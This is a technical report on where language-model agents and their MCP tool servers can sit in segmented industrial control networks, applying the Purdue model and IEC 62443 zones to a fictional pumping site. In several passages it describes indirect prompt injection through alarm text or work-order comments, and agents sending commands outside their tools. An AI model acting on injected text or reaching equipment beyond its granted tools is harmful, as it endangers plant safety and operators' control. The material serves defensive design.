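# Placing language-model agents inside segmented operational technology networks

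## Control networks, their separation from office networks, and language-model agents

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps of a water works or the breakers of a substation. Information technology (IT) handles business data. Established practice is to keep the two on separate networks with a guarded connection between them, because an intruder who reaches the control side can move machinery. Language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and receives the results, are new to these plants. Engineers can use one to look up readings, explain an alarm or, if permitted, change a setting. The agent needs plant data, but its model often runs in a provider's data centre, outside the plant's network barriers.

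### Priorities in OT and in IT

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued a widely used public guide to OT security in September 2023. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of it in January. The guide defines OT broadly, including building automation, transport systems and door-access systems as well as factories and power plants. Much of this equipment originated when engineers added digital parts to machinery that had run on mechanical or analogue controls.

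For office systems, security specialists usually rank confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has altered the data), then availability. In a substation the order is reversed, according to *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026). The power must stay on, and a delay of seconds can damage equipment or destabilize the grid. NIST puts human safety above all three goals and treats any security measure that impairs it as unacceptable. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible on a payroll system, but on an operator's console it could keep someone from stopping a pump in an emergency.

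The ranking affects how plants maintain their computers. An office can reboot a server at lunchtime, but a plant often has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the plant also both need to test an update before anyone installs it. NIST puts the life of office components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15, sometimes more. Many older devices lack encryption, error logs or even passwords, and don't have the spare memory to add them. Some vendors also withdraw support if the owner installs third-party software without their approval, and this condition would apply to an agent too.

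Several old communication protocols still in wide use have no built-in check on who sent a message, so a forged command looks just like a genuine one. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues describe how attackers have exploited such weaknesses. In 2015 intruders went through the IT networks of Ukrainian utilities and cut power to 230,000 customers. In December 2016 the Industroyer malware sent correctly formed commands to open circuit breakers and blacked out part of Kyiv for an hour. When a device accepts any correctly formed command, most of its protection has to come from limits on who can reach it, which is the reason to separate control networks from office networks.

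### Controllers, screens and servers

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target (the set point) and works out a correction, and an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries out the correction. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs in a fixed cycle. Loops can nest, so that the result of one becomes the set point of another. According to NIST, a loop's cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process.

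Operators work with controllers through a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI). *ICS-SimLab* (Brown, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software kit for simulating control systems, describes the HMI as a client that requests values from the PLC to display and sends it commands for manual control. Where equipment is spread over a wide area, as in a water network or a pipeline, operators use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to monitor and command many controllers from one place. A SCADA server collects readings from the field, raises alarms and sends commands to the controllers. The PLC at each site runs the local process, and ordinarily continues to do so if the link to the control room fails.

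A tag is a named data point in such a system, such as a pump's run state or a tank's level. A historian is a database that stores time-stamped tag values and events, often for years. Engineers use it to find out why something happened. The engineering workstation is the computer they use to write PLC programs and load them into the controllers.

An operator who changes a set point gives the controller a new target, but the limits in its program still apply. An engineer who loads a new program can remove those limits. Permission to "write to the PLC" can mean either action.

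### The Purdue levels and the industrial DMZ

The usual map of this equipment is the Purdue model (in full, the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture), which sorts it into levels by function. It came out of Purdue University in the early 1990s, in work that Theodore Williams published in 1992. It was meant to describe how a manufacturing enterprise fits together, from business planning down to the machines, so that planners could connect the computers at each stage. It was not a security standard and set no rules for firewalls or passwords, but security practitioners later adopted it because the boundaries between functions were convenient places to put a firewall. Niedermaier (2026) calls it the de facto standard for designing secure OT networks in *The Purdue Model*, a set of teaching notes, and that is a fair account of how people use it now.

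Level 0 is the physical process, with its sensors, motors, pumps and valves. Level 1 has the devices that control it directly: PLCs, the remote terminal units that do a similar job at outlying sites, and the protective relays of the power grid. Level 2 has the SCADA system, the operator screens and the engineering workstations. Commands people issue here act on equipment straight away.

Level 3 serves the whole site and contains historians and the manufacturing execution systems that schedule and track production. Level 4 is the site's business network, with email, reporting, and the software for orders, stock and accounts. Level 5 is the wider corporate network and its links to cloud services, business partners and the internet. Many descriptions, including that of Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues, treat levels 4 and 5 together as ordinary IT.

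Most current diagrams show another layer between levels 3 and 4, the industrial DMZ (from "demilitarised zone"), often numbered 3.5. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues describe it as a later addition to the original model that industry has widely adopted. It is a buffer network with a firewall on each side. Machines inside it relay and inspect all traffic between OT and IT, so that no connection runs straight through. It typically contains a server that holds software patches, a jump server (a hardened machine that remote staff must log in to before going further) and sometimes a data diode, hardware that physically allows data to travel in only one direction.

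The sample firewall policy in Niedermaier's notes allows the historian to copy its data across the boundary between level 3 and the DMZ, through named ports and between named machines. It also allows machines at level 3 to fetch patches from the DMZ. The firewall refuses and logs every attempt to connect from IT to OT, including direct queries to the historian's database. A single exception can undo this separation. Niedermaier's example is a remote-access tunnel that ends at level 2, which lets its user bypass the DMZ.

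The Purdue levels describe roles, and the cabling does not have to follow them. In NIST's example of a SCADA control centre, the historian shares a local network with the control server and engineering workstations, although the textbook model puts it a level higher. Newer arrangements fit the model even less well. Companies now coordinate thousands of small solar plants and batteries over the internet, on paths that cross several Purdue levels without passing through a traditional OT boundary. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues conclude that the model has become a baseline and that IEC 62443 zones offer a more flexible way to plan.

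### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial automation security, defines a zone as a group of assets with the same security requirements and a conduit as a controlled communication path between zones. Purdue levels classify machines by what they do, whereas zones group them by how much protection they need. Two PLCs both belong to level 1, but their owner has good reason to put them in different zones if one doses chlorine and the other runs a fountain. A zone can also span two levels, for example by containing a PLC, its operator screen and its SCADA server. The DMZ commonly becomes a zone of its own, with a conduit on either side. The Purdue levels are fixed, but the owner chooses the number of zones. After a risk assessment, the owner draws the zones and grades each from 1 to 4 by the strength of attacker it should withstand. The standard calls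 these grades security levels, which are unrelated to Purdue levels.

### A small pumping site

For example, a fictional pumping site lifts water from a well field to a hilltop tank that supplies a town. One PLC runs the two pumps at the foot of the hill. Another, at the tank, reads the water level and controls the outlet valve. A SCADA server polls both controllers every few seconds. Operators use its screens to start and stop the pumps and to set the water levels at which pumping begins and ends.

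The historian keeps the tag values, the alarm messages and the notes that operators type at the end of a shift. It continuously copies all of this to a second historian in the DMZ. Planners and managers on the office network read the copy and have no route to the original.

| Part of the site | Purdue level | Exchanges data with |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, tank, valve, sensors | 0 | The PLCs |
| Pump PLC and tank PLC | 1 | The SCADA server |
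| SCADA server and operator screens | 2 | Both PLCs, the historian |
| Historian | 3 | The SCADA server, the DMZ copy |
| Copy of the historian | 3.5 (DMZ) | The historian, office computers |
| Office network, with internet access | 4 and 5 | The DMZ copy, the outside world |

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no network connection of its own and cannot read a tag. An agent is the model together with ordinary software that acts on what the model writes. The software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies either with an answer or with a tool call, a structured request to use one of those tools with particular inputs. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back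 to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

Suppose a planner at the pumping site asks why the tank ran low last night. The model's first tool call requests the tank-level readings from ten in the evening to six in the morning. The software queries the DMZ copy of the historian and adds the readings to the context. They show a steady fall from two o'clock, so the model next requests the run state of both pumps and the alarms for that hour. The software returns the record of a pump that stopped, an overload alarm and an operator's note about a blocked strainer. On the third pass, the model writes its explanation.

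The agent could not have operated a pump in this exchange because it had no tool for doing so. If it had a tool that writes to the SCADA server, the same cycle could end with a command to the pump PLC. The alarm text and the operator's note entered the agent's context as ordinary text, alongside the planner's question. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

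The software reaches the model through a model API, the network interface that accepts the context and returns the output. With a hosted model, each pass of the cycle sends an outbound request to the provider. In the usual design, the model retains nothing between requests, so the software resends the accumulated context, including plant readings, with each one. A plant can also run a smaller model on its own hardware, in which case the API is at an address on the local network.

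Tools need a common format if one agent is to work with many systems. The most prominent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A tool server provides a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The agent's software passes this list to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. In Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*, the controls engineer Tobey Strauch follows a simplified request. The message names a sensor-reading function and a temperature probe, and the server translates it into the address and protocol that the PLC uses, then returns a single value, 24.7 degrees. The protocol carries both reads and writes, so a command such as "Stop motor 3" would be sent the same way. What the agent can do depends on which tools the server's owner chose to offer.

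Strauch expects the MCP layer to add 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay, while a machine control loop has to finish in under 10 milliseconds. The model also needs time to generate text, which commonly takes seconds. An agent is therefore far too slow to replace the PLC in a fast loop, but it can do the slower work of an operator or engineer, including changing set points.

Strauch also maintains that an agent can communicate with a machine only through the MCP layer. This is doubtful as a general rule, because MCP is a message format and blocks nothing by itself. If an agent can run its own code on a computer that the firewalls allow to reach the PLC, it could send commands in Modbus, which Brown and colleagues call the most widely used industrial protocol. Strauch's other safeguard is sounder. The PLC's own program can check each incoming value and reject any outside safe limits.

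### How far real plants match the diagrams

All of this assumes that the plant's actual network resembles the one in the drawing. In September 2026 Forescout, which sells network-security products, published an analysis of 47,700 network segments. One figure from it was widely reported and appears in the headline of Kovacs (2026), *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*.

Here, "fully isolated" means only that a segment contains OT devices and no other kind. Forescout sorted devices into IT, OT, medical devices and internet of things (IoT) devices such as networked cameras. Of the segments with at least one OT device, 13% contained only OT devices. 三村 (2026) points out in *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク* that Forescout did not measure whether firewalls, access lists or login controls worked, so we cannot conclude that the other 87% are open to attack.

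The measure can mislead in both directions. If Forescout's software classifies an ordinary Windows server as IT, the pumping site would fail the test whenever its SCADA server shared a segment with the PLCs, however good the firewall around them. A segment containing only PLCs would pass even if its firewall let all traffic through.

The sample is large, with 209 organisations and more than 2.5 million devices, but it includes hospital equipment and shop tills as well as industrial plants. 三村 found no published breakdown by region, count of organisations per industry or dates for the data collection. A rate for water works or power stations cannot be calculated from it. Forescout also has a commercial interest in the result, since the continuous device inventory and monitoring it recommends are close to what it sells.

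Even so, *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that nearly half of the segments with OT or medical devices also contained IT and IoT equipment, and that the average segment held 54 devices. Of 2,266 segments with networked cameras, only 51 held cameras alone; the rest typically also had workstations and servers. *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices*, a November 2026 press release from Claroty, another security vendor, reports games consoles and connected cars on operational, healthcare and commercial networks. The tens of thousands of consumer devices were a fraction of one per cent of the more than 45 million devices.

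Niedermaier advises anyone assessing a plant to start by mapping the existing network onto the Purdue levels. The same advice applies to anyone about to install an agent. The network drawing may show a tool server alongside only the historian, when the server actually shares its segment with cameras and office computers. Any of those machines can then try to connect to the server unless something on the segment blocks them.

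## Where each part of an agent can sit, from field devices to the cloud

The parts of an agent can run on different computers at different levels of the Purdue model. A planner may type a question on an office laptop at level 4 while the model runs in a provider's data centre and the tool server fetches readings from a SCADA server at level 2. An engineer has to locate each part separately to work out what the agent could do to the plant.

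### The parts and where they run

Six parts of an agent can sit in different places: the model, the agent software that runs the cycle, the tool server, a data store, the credentials and the user's screen (usually a chat window). The data store holds material for the agent to search, such as manuals, old work orders and exported readings. Credentials are the passwords, keys and certificates the software uses to log in to other machines.

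The parts of an agent can sit on different machines, as in *wago-plc-mcp-server*, a community project for PLCs from the German manufacturer WAGO. In its shared plant server setup, each engineer runs a chat program such as Claude Desktop, which combines the user interface with the agent software and uses a model that Anthropic hosts. The tool server runs on a computer in the OT network and stores the controllers' passwords, so the engineer's computer needs only a key to the tool server.

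Placing a tool server between the engineers' computers and the PLCs takes two firewall rules, one allowing the computers to connect to the tool server and one allowing the tool server to connect to the PLCs. The computers cannot reach a PLC directly, but a sentence typed on one of them can still change a PLC's settings through the tool server. A firewall that checks only addresses and ports will allow both connections, because it cannot detect that the tool server links them.

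The tool server makes no cloud calls, so the project's documentation describes it as suitable for air-gapped networks (those with no outside connection). However, a chat program with a hosted model sends the server's results to the model's provider. The plant would also need a local model for the whole agent to work without an outside connection.

The agent software can also run outside the plant. The documentation includes a sample for OpenAI's API in which OpenAI's computers run the cycle and call the tool server. The plant then has to make its tool server reachable from the provider's side, because outbound requests to the model are not enough.

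### Why the tool server sets the limits

The tool server is the part of the agent that connects to equipment. Its location determines which machines it can reach, its credentials determine what it can do on them, and its list of tools narrows both further. Moving the model from the cloud into the plant changes none of these limits.

At the pumping site, the agent cannot start a pump if its tool server sits in the DMZ with a read-only account on the historian copy, whatever text the model produces. Running the tool server on the SCADA server with an operator's account would let the agent start one, even though the user and the chat window are still in the office.

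Credentials also affect how far a mistake spreads. The WAGO server can use one user name and password for every controller, and it sends requests to many controllers in parallel. Its developers tested it with 16 controllers and expect it to handle more than 100. One of their example requests sets a new time server on every controller in a building, so a wrong address would reach all of them.

The server logs each change against the first eight characters of the key that authorised it. If several engineers share a key, the log cannot distinguish between them. In guidance from December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, recommend that logs record an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of users and machines.

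The exception is an agent that can run its own code on a computer with a route to the PLCs. Claude Code, another client that the WAGO project supports, can run commands on the engineer's computer, so where the agent software runs matters as much in that case.

The data store's location affects who can read and alter its contents, even though the store cannot operate machinery. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that network diagrams, asset inventories and control-logic diagrams remain useful to attackers for a long time. If an engineer builds a searchable collection of them for an office agent, files that were previously only on the engineering workstation are now also at level 4.

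### Office network and DMZ

At levels 4 and 5 the agent works with exported data. At the pumping site it could combine the historian copy with maintenance records and electricity prices. It can write reports and, if the owner allows it, work orders or purchase requests. This placement suits comparisons between sites and questions about weeks of operation, for which data a few minutes old is good enough.

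A fault here mostly costs money or misleads someone. In a fictional case of predictive maintenance for an industrial generator, CISA and ASD's ACSC list the risk that staff replace equipment too early. The agent's error reaches the plant only if a person or another automated system acts on it.

A tool server in the DMZ can read the same historian copy and gives the owner one place to log every agent's queries. A badly written query might slow the copy for everyone in the office, but the original historian would keep running. Write access needs care because an agent that could alter files on the DMZ's patch server could affect level 3 computers it has no connection to.

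The separation that the DMZ provides can also weaken over time. The historian copy lags behind the original, so someone who wants fresher readings may add a firewall rule that lets the tool server query level 3 directly. The server would then accept requests from the office and open connections into OT, linking the two sides the DMZ is meant to separate.

### Site operations

At level 3, the agent can read the original historian, production schedules and quality records. It can help prepare a shift handover or trace a fault soon after it occurs. If it has write permission, it could change schedules, recipes (the stored settings for making a product) or maintenance plans.

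These changes affect equipment only later, when people and machines carry them out. Suppose the agent plans the pumping site's day around cheap night-time electricity and underestimates the morning demand. The tank would run low at breakfast even if every command that followed was valid.

An agent can also put too much load on the historian and the network. If it repeatedly requests months of readings, it competes with the SCADA server for the capacity of both. In the generator example, CISA and ASD's ACSC set a condition that data collection must not push network use past 80% of bandwidth.

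### SCADA server and engineering workstation

A tool server on the SCADA server, at level 2, has access to live values and alarms. If it has an operator's rights, it can do what an operator does, such as start a pump or change the water level at which pumping begins. It could save an operator from searching dozens of screens during a disturbance, but a wrong command acts on the equipment within seconds.

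Administrator rights extend to the SCADA configuration, including alarm conditions. If an agent lowered the pumping site's low-level alarm from 1.5 metres to 0.5 metres, the change would not affect the pumps, but operators would get the warning much later the next time the tank drained. This kind of fault is harder to notice than a wrong pump command because it has no visible effect until something else goes wrong.

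The engineering workstation is also at level 2, and access to it allows deeper changes. *TiaMcpServer 2.0.0*, a package with 42 tools for Siemens's TIA Portal programming software, lets an agent browse a project, export and import blocks of PLC program, and run compile checks. The agent can save an engineer much of the work of tracing references through an old program. An imported block changes the project on the workstation and affects the plant once the project is loaded into a controller. A faulty block could remove the limits that would have blocked a bad set point, and it would stay in the controller after the agent's session ended.

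### Controllers

A tool server can also connect straight to a level 1 controller. *MCP server for python-snap7, enabling MCP clients to interact with Siemens PLCs* provides tools that read and write a PLC's memory and can start or stop the PLC. This is useful on a test bench for setting a value and seeing how the program responds. In a running plant, the direct connection bypasses the SCADA server, including whatever checks and operator logs the owner has set up there. Stopping the PLC stops its control program and leaves the pumps and valves in whatever state their designers chose for that event.

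The WAGO project also connects to controllers, but only through their management interface. It cannot read or write sensor and output values or change the control program. Its documentation presents this as a reassurance, which is fair for set points, but the same interface can change a controller's network address, switch on remote login, reboot the device and update its firmware. A reboot interrupts control until it finishes, and a wrong network setting could cut the controller off from the SCADA server.

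A typical PLC has far too little memory to run a language model. Level 0 devices such as level sensors and valves can supply data to an agent but cannot run one.

### Response times and control cycles

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet OT's timing requirements, and that this matters most when the system takes an active part in control. They give no figures, but simple arithmetic shows the size of the gap.

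An agent's response time is the total time taken by all its passes through the model. The question about the low tank took three passes, so at an assumed five seconds each, the answer would arrive after 15 seconds. In that time, a PLC that repeats its program every 20 milliseconds completes 750 cycles, and a SCADA server that polls every three seconds collects five new sets of readings. A 15-second delay makes no difference to a level 3 schedule that covers a shift or a day.

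The Purdue level is only a rough guide to speed, because processes at the same level change at very different rates. If the liquid in the tank falls by 20 centimetres an hour, it drops less than a millimetre while the agent works. But when a pump stops abruptly, a pressure wave travels along a steel main at roughly a kilometre a second and can damage the pipe before the model finishes its first reply, so protection against this has to be in the pipework and the controller.

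An agent can also act too fast for the process it controls. Suppose a water works lets an agent set the chlorine dose, and treated water takes 20 minutes to reach the sensor that measures the result. If the agent checks the sensor every 15 seconds, it would find no improvement after its first increase and might raise the dose many times before the first change reached the sensor. In nested control loops, engineers make the outer loop several times slower than the inner one. An agent that adjusts set points needs a similar minimum wait between changes.

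Average response time isn't a sufficient test either. Many PLCs have a watchdog timer that registers a fault if a program cycle runs too long, so engineers can design around a known maximum. A request to a hosted model may wait in a queue, fail and have to start again. Local connections also add delays. By default, the WAGO server allows a controller 45 seconds to answer a management request.

The table below summarizes the placements. Each position is where the tool server sits, and entries in the write column apply only if the owner has granted permission. The time scales are typical orders of magnitude.

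| Tool server's position | Can read | Can write | Useful for | Possible result of a fault | Time scale of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office network (levels 4 and 5) | Exported readings, business records | Reports, work orders | Planning, comparing sites | Wasted maintenance, bad advice | Hours to weeks |
| DMZ (3.5) | Historian copy | Files and requests in the DMZ | Logged access to recent data | Slow data service, a path into OT | Minutes to hours |
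| Site operations (3) | Historian, schedules, quality records | Schedules, recipes | Fault tracing, shift handover | Wrong production plan, overloaded historian | Minutes to days |
| SCADA server (2) | Live values, alarms | Set points, commands, alarm limits | Help during disturbances | Wrong pump command, missing alarm | Seconds |
| Engineering workstation (2) | PLC programs, hardware settings | PLC programs | Programming, documentation | Lasting error in control logic | Hours to days for the work; milliseconds once loaded |
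| Controller connection (1) | PLC memory or device settings | The same, plus start, stop or reboot | Testing, managing many devices | Loss of control or of communication | Milliseconds |

### The placement table in the December 2025 guidance

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance with other US agencies and with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning in general and includes a table matching uses of AI to Purdue levels. The agencies distinguish language models from predictive models, which learn from plant data to forecast or classify.

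According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Field devices at level 0 supply the training data. Some modern PLCs at level 1 run small pre-trained models, for instance to detect anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state. At level 2, models look for early signs of trouble in SCADA data and alert operators. At level 3, they use historian data to predict when equipment will need maintenance. The agencies say language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from OT. They also list agents at these levels, for improving business processes.

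The word "typically" allows for exceptions. The table gives examples of established and potential uses and does not prohibit a language model at level 2 or 3. Its level 3 entry for decision support refers to AI models that give operators recommendations, without specifying the kind of model, so it could include a language model that explains an alarm.

The agencies are much firmer about safety, writing that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. They consider language models too unreliable for this because a model can produce a plausible but false answer and an operator may act on it. In the guidance, "safety" means only the prevention of physical harm to people or property.

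An agent that decides whether a high-pressure alarm is genuine is making a safety decision, while one that summarises last month's pump faults is not. In between are actions such as changing an alarm limit, which may look routine but can determine whether anyone learns of a dangerous condition in time. The sensible reading is to classify an action by what depends on it, which would make many of the writes available at level 2 safety decisions. For other kinds of control, the agencies advise limiting what AI does without a human in the loop.

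Owners may not always choose where an agent runs. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some OT devices now come with built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over which AI features are switched on.

### Products that connect language models to plant software

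Several products already connect language models to software at levels 2 and 3, where the agencies' table lists mostly predictive models. In one design Siemens describes, its Industrial Edge software collects data from field equipment, and WinCC OA, a SCADA package, combines the data at factory level. A tool server then links WinCC OA to models from providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Siemens argues that plain-language questions simplify operation and troubleshooting, and that customers avoid depending on a single provider. It also lists "controlled execution of operational commands" as a function but doesn't describe the controls.

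ETM professional control, which makes WinCC OA, is a Siemens company according to WinCC OA's news page. It publishes the *WinCC OA MCP Server* in the npm software directory, at version 1.3.1. The server runs as a process inside the SCADA project, so it sits at level 2 wherever the user is. One request suggested in its documentation is to set a pump to 50%. Other tools can change or delete alarm settings, alter permitted value ranges and stop parts of the SCADA software. The documentation warns that changes directly affect connected industrial processes and that users proceed at their own risk.

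An owner can leave out the write tools, but the instructions for doing so are inconsistent. The sample settings for version 1.3.1 enable a tool that writes values and leave the read-only alternative disabled. On the WinCC OA project page on GitHub, which is apparently newer, a read-only set is labeled as the default, but it appears directly below another active line that includes the write tool. A separate read-only example on the same page includes a tool for managing OPC UA connections (links to other industrial equipment), although a warning on that page says to exclude this tool to prevent writes. Anyone who installs the package should check which tools the running server offers. A related add-on for a code editor, *WinCC OA MCP Server*, is labeled experimental.

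Ignition, a platform for building SCADA systems from the US company Inductive Automation, is at an earlier stage. Inductive Automation (2025) announced an MCP module in September 2025 as a proof of concept and planned to release it in 2026. The company argued that a model on its own can draw only on its training data, whereas MCP gives it access to live tags and databases. In *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?*, paul-griffith (2026) reported the early-access version in February 2026. The company has since moved the full release to February 2027, according to a later reply in *MCP Module Early Access*. The early version will keep working with Ignition 8.3 but will get no new features.

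Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access* describes an early version of the module that is free and unsupported. The module contains no ready-made tools, so users write a script for each one, and those scripts determine whether an agent can change a set point. The sample configuration gives an agent every tool in a chosen project, which the company describes as useful for testing, but an owner can list individual tools instead. In the company's survey of people who downloaded the module, about 80% planned to use agents for project development, such as writing scripts and building screens. These are early adopters who chose to respond, but their answers suggest that the first use is engineering work rather than running the plant.

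ThingWorx, a platform for applications that use industrial data, has gone further towards general use. PTC's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a tool server inside ThingWorx 10.1, released as a public preview in December 2025. Version 10.2 made the server generally available and added agents that run alongside it inside the platform, according to PTC's *ThingWorx 10.2 is available now*. TPG's *Velotic Launches to Shape Future of Industrial & Manufacturing Software* announced that ThingWorx had passed from PTC to a new company, Velotic.

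In PTC's ThingWorx, an owner can offer existing services to an agent as tools. A service may retrieve data or perform an action, so an agent can make writes if the owner offers a service that makes them. PTC argues that a common protocol replaces custom connections between systems. In PTC's example, an agent compares equipment performance at factories in the United States, Germany and Mexico. This is a reading task, and it fits the agencies' description of work at levels 4 and 5.

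The WAGO project is available as open-source software. Its developers argue that engineers can ask about a mixed fleet of controllers without knowing the name of each setting, for instance to find every unit with old firmware. Version 2.1.1 allows changes to device settings and relies on the assistant to ask for confirmation first. The documentation describes no confirmation step in the server itself. An undated but seemingly later description of *wago-plc-mcp-server* describes stricter controls. The server refuses all writes until the user enables them, and reboots, factory resets and firmware methods stay blocked until an administrator allows the exact method.

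Power and water operators are also getting agents from their control-system suppliers. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes the agents Emerson launched in July for its Ovation control system. The company says they help operators resolve issues faster.

Most of the benefits these makers describe come from reading data. Finding old firmware, comparing factories and explaining a fault do not require a tool that can change anything in the plant. The case for write access is weaker and rests mainly on convenience, such as avoiding the tedium of fixing the clocks on a hundred controllers by hand.

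In these products, the connection between the user and the tool server can also be unencrypted. By default, the WAGO server accepts its access key over an unencrypted connection. The WinCC OA instructions for connecting from another computer include an option that permits unencrypted traffic. Some Ignition users reported on the company's forum that they had turned off the secure connection requirement to get their chat program working, at least one of them in a test environment. Anyone who can capture traffic on that part of the network could copy a key sent unencrypted and use the agent's tools without going through the agent.

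## Assigning an agent to zones and conduits under IEC 62443

The Purdue level of a tool server shows roughly what an agent could do to a plant, but not how much protection the agent needs. Two parts of IEC 62443 deal with this. Part 3-2 (2020) sets out a procedure for dividing a plant into zones and conduits and choosing a security level for each. Part 3-3 (2013) lists the technical requirements for each level.

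The procedure has seven steps. The owner defines the system, assesses its initial risk, partitions it into zones and conduits, compares the initial risk with the risk the organisation will accept, assesses each zone and conduit in detail, documents the requirements and formally approves them.

The pumping site is small enough to serve as an example for all seven. Suppose its owner wants an agent that explains alarms to the operators, adjusts the tank levels at which pumping starts and stops, and opens work orders in the maintenance system on the office network. The agent uses a hosted model.

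### The perimeter and the worst case

The owner begins by drawing a perimeter around the system and listing every access point in it. At the pumping site, the perimeter encloses the two PLCs, the SCADA server and its screens, the historian and the DMZ. The existing access points are the office route to the historian copy, a contractor's remote login and the laptops technicians bring on site. The agent adds a connection to the model's provider, a link to the office maintenance system and a channel for its software updates.

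Some access points are easy to miss. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in six other countries, gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside an OT network. Such a link is part of the network's edge even if it does not appear on any diagram. The pumping site could well have one between the hilltop tank and the control room.

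The initial risk assessment considers the worst outcome with no security measures in place. If someone stopped the pumps, the town would eventually run out of water, and low pressure could let contaminated groundwater seep into the pipes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states in the six months to October, causing pressure loss and flooding.

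This worst case stays the same because the same pumps and valve are involved, but the agent adds another way to cause it. The owner can't lower the initial risk by citing the model's training or its good record so far, because this step doesn't count any safeguards.

### The partition rules

Part 3-2 requires the owner to put control-system assets in different zones from business systems, and safety-related assets in different zones from other control assets. If the owner cannot separate the safety-related assets, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related. Either separation can be physical or logical, so a correctly configured firewall is enough.

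The standard also recommends separate zones for devices that connect only temporarily, for wireless devices, and for devices that connect through networks outside the system. An owner can depart from these recommendations but should have a reason.

Suppose the pumping site has a safety controller that stops the pumps if pressure in the main gets too high. If the agent's tool server shared a zone with this controller, the whole zone would become safety-related, with the agent inside it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against letting language models make safety decisions, so the owner should keep the agent out of the controller's zone and give it no account on the controller.

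The recommendation on temporary devices matters because a technician's laptop may now have a coding agent on it. The agent could be on the control network for an afternoon without appearing in the zone drawing. The recommendation on external networks applies to any agent that uses a hosted model.

An owner who follows all of these might draw six zones: safety, control (the two PLCs), SCADA (the server, screens and historian), engineering (the workstation and visiting laptops), the DMZ, and one for the agent. The office network stays outside the system.

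### The conduits that the agent creates

The agent's tasks require six connections:

| Connection | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Operator's chat window and agent | Questions and answers |
| Agent and SCADA server | Live readings, alarms, changes to pumping levels |
| Agent and historian | Queries and past readings |
| Agent and office maintenance system | Existing and new work orders |
| Agent and model provider | Context out, answers and tool calls back |
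| Software supplier and agent | Updates |

An agent that holds credentials for two zones joins them, even though a firewall can allow or refuse each of its connections separately. If a maintenance clerk types a comment into a work order and the agent reads it while investigating an alarm, the comment can affect whether the agent changes a pumping level.

An agent connected to *n* zones or outside networks can carry information from any one of them to any other, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) one-way paths. Connections to the office, the SCADA zone and the model provider make six paths, and a fourth connection raises the total to 12. Many of these paths are harmless, such as the one that carries pump readings into a work order. The owner needs to find the paths that end in a write to equipment and then ask who can insert text at the start of each one.

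The simplest remedy is to remove a credential. If the agent only drafts a work order and an operator copies it into the maintenance system, the agent no longer needs an office account, which removes two-thirds of the paths. If the owner keeps both credentials, the agent needs at least the protection required for the most critical zone it can write to.

### Restricting data flow at the boundary

Part 3-3 groups its requirements under seven headings, one of which, "restricted data flow", covers traffic between zones. From security level 2 upwards, the boundary must deny by default, blocking all traffic except what the owner has specifically allowed. At levels 3 and 4 it must also support island mode, in which the owner cuts all communication across the boundary, and it must fail closed, so that traffic stops if the boundary device breaks down.

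For an agent, deny by default has to apply in two places. On the network, the firewall should allow outbound connections only to the model provider's address, because a general permission for web traffic would let the agent reach almost anything. But the tools on a tool server usually share one address and port, so a firewall rule that lets the agent read the tank level also lets it change an alarm limit if the server offers a tool for that. The owner therefore also has to apply deny by default to the tool list and the permissions of the agent's account.

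In island mode, an agent with a hosted model stops working. Part 3-3 requires a plant's essential functions to continue when the boundary is in island mode or has failed closed. These include safety functions, control of the process and the operators' ability to view and command it. So the agent can't be the only means of performing any of these functions. If the operators came to rely on the agent to raise the pumping level before each morning's peak, they would need a manual way to do this and enough practice to use it.

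IEC 62443 also requires control systems to be able to block email and similar person-to-person messages from outside, and at security levels 3 and 4 to be able to prohibit such messages altogether. An agent that summarised a supervisor's mailbox as well as explaining alarms would bring outside email back into the control system, even with no mail program running there.

### Setting target security levels

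In the fourth step, the owner compares the initial risk with what the organisation will tolerate. Leaving a town without water far exceeds that limit for most utilities, so the procedure continues to the detailed assessment. For each zone and conduit, the owner lists threats and vulnerabilities, estimates consequences and likelihood, and sets a target security level. The owner then accounts for existing protections and adds more until the remaining risk is tolerable.

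The standard defines the levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

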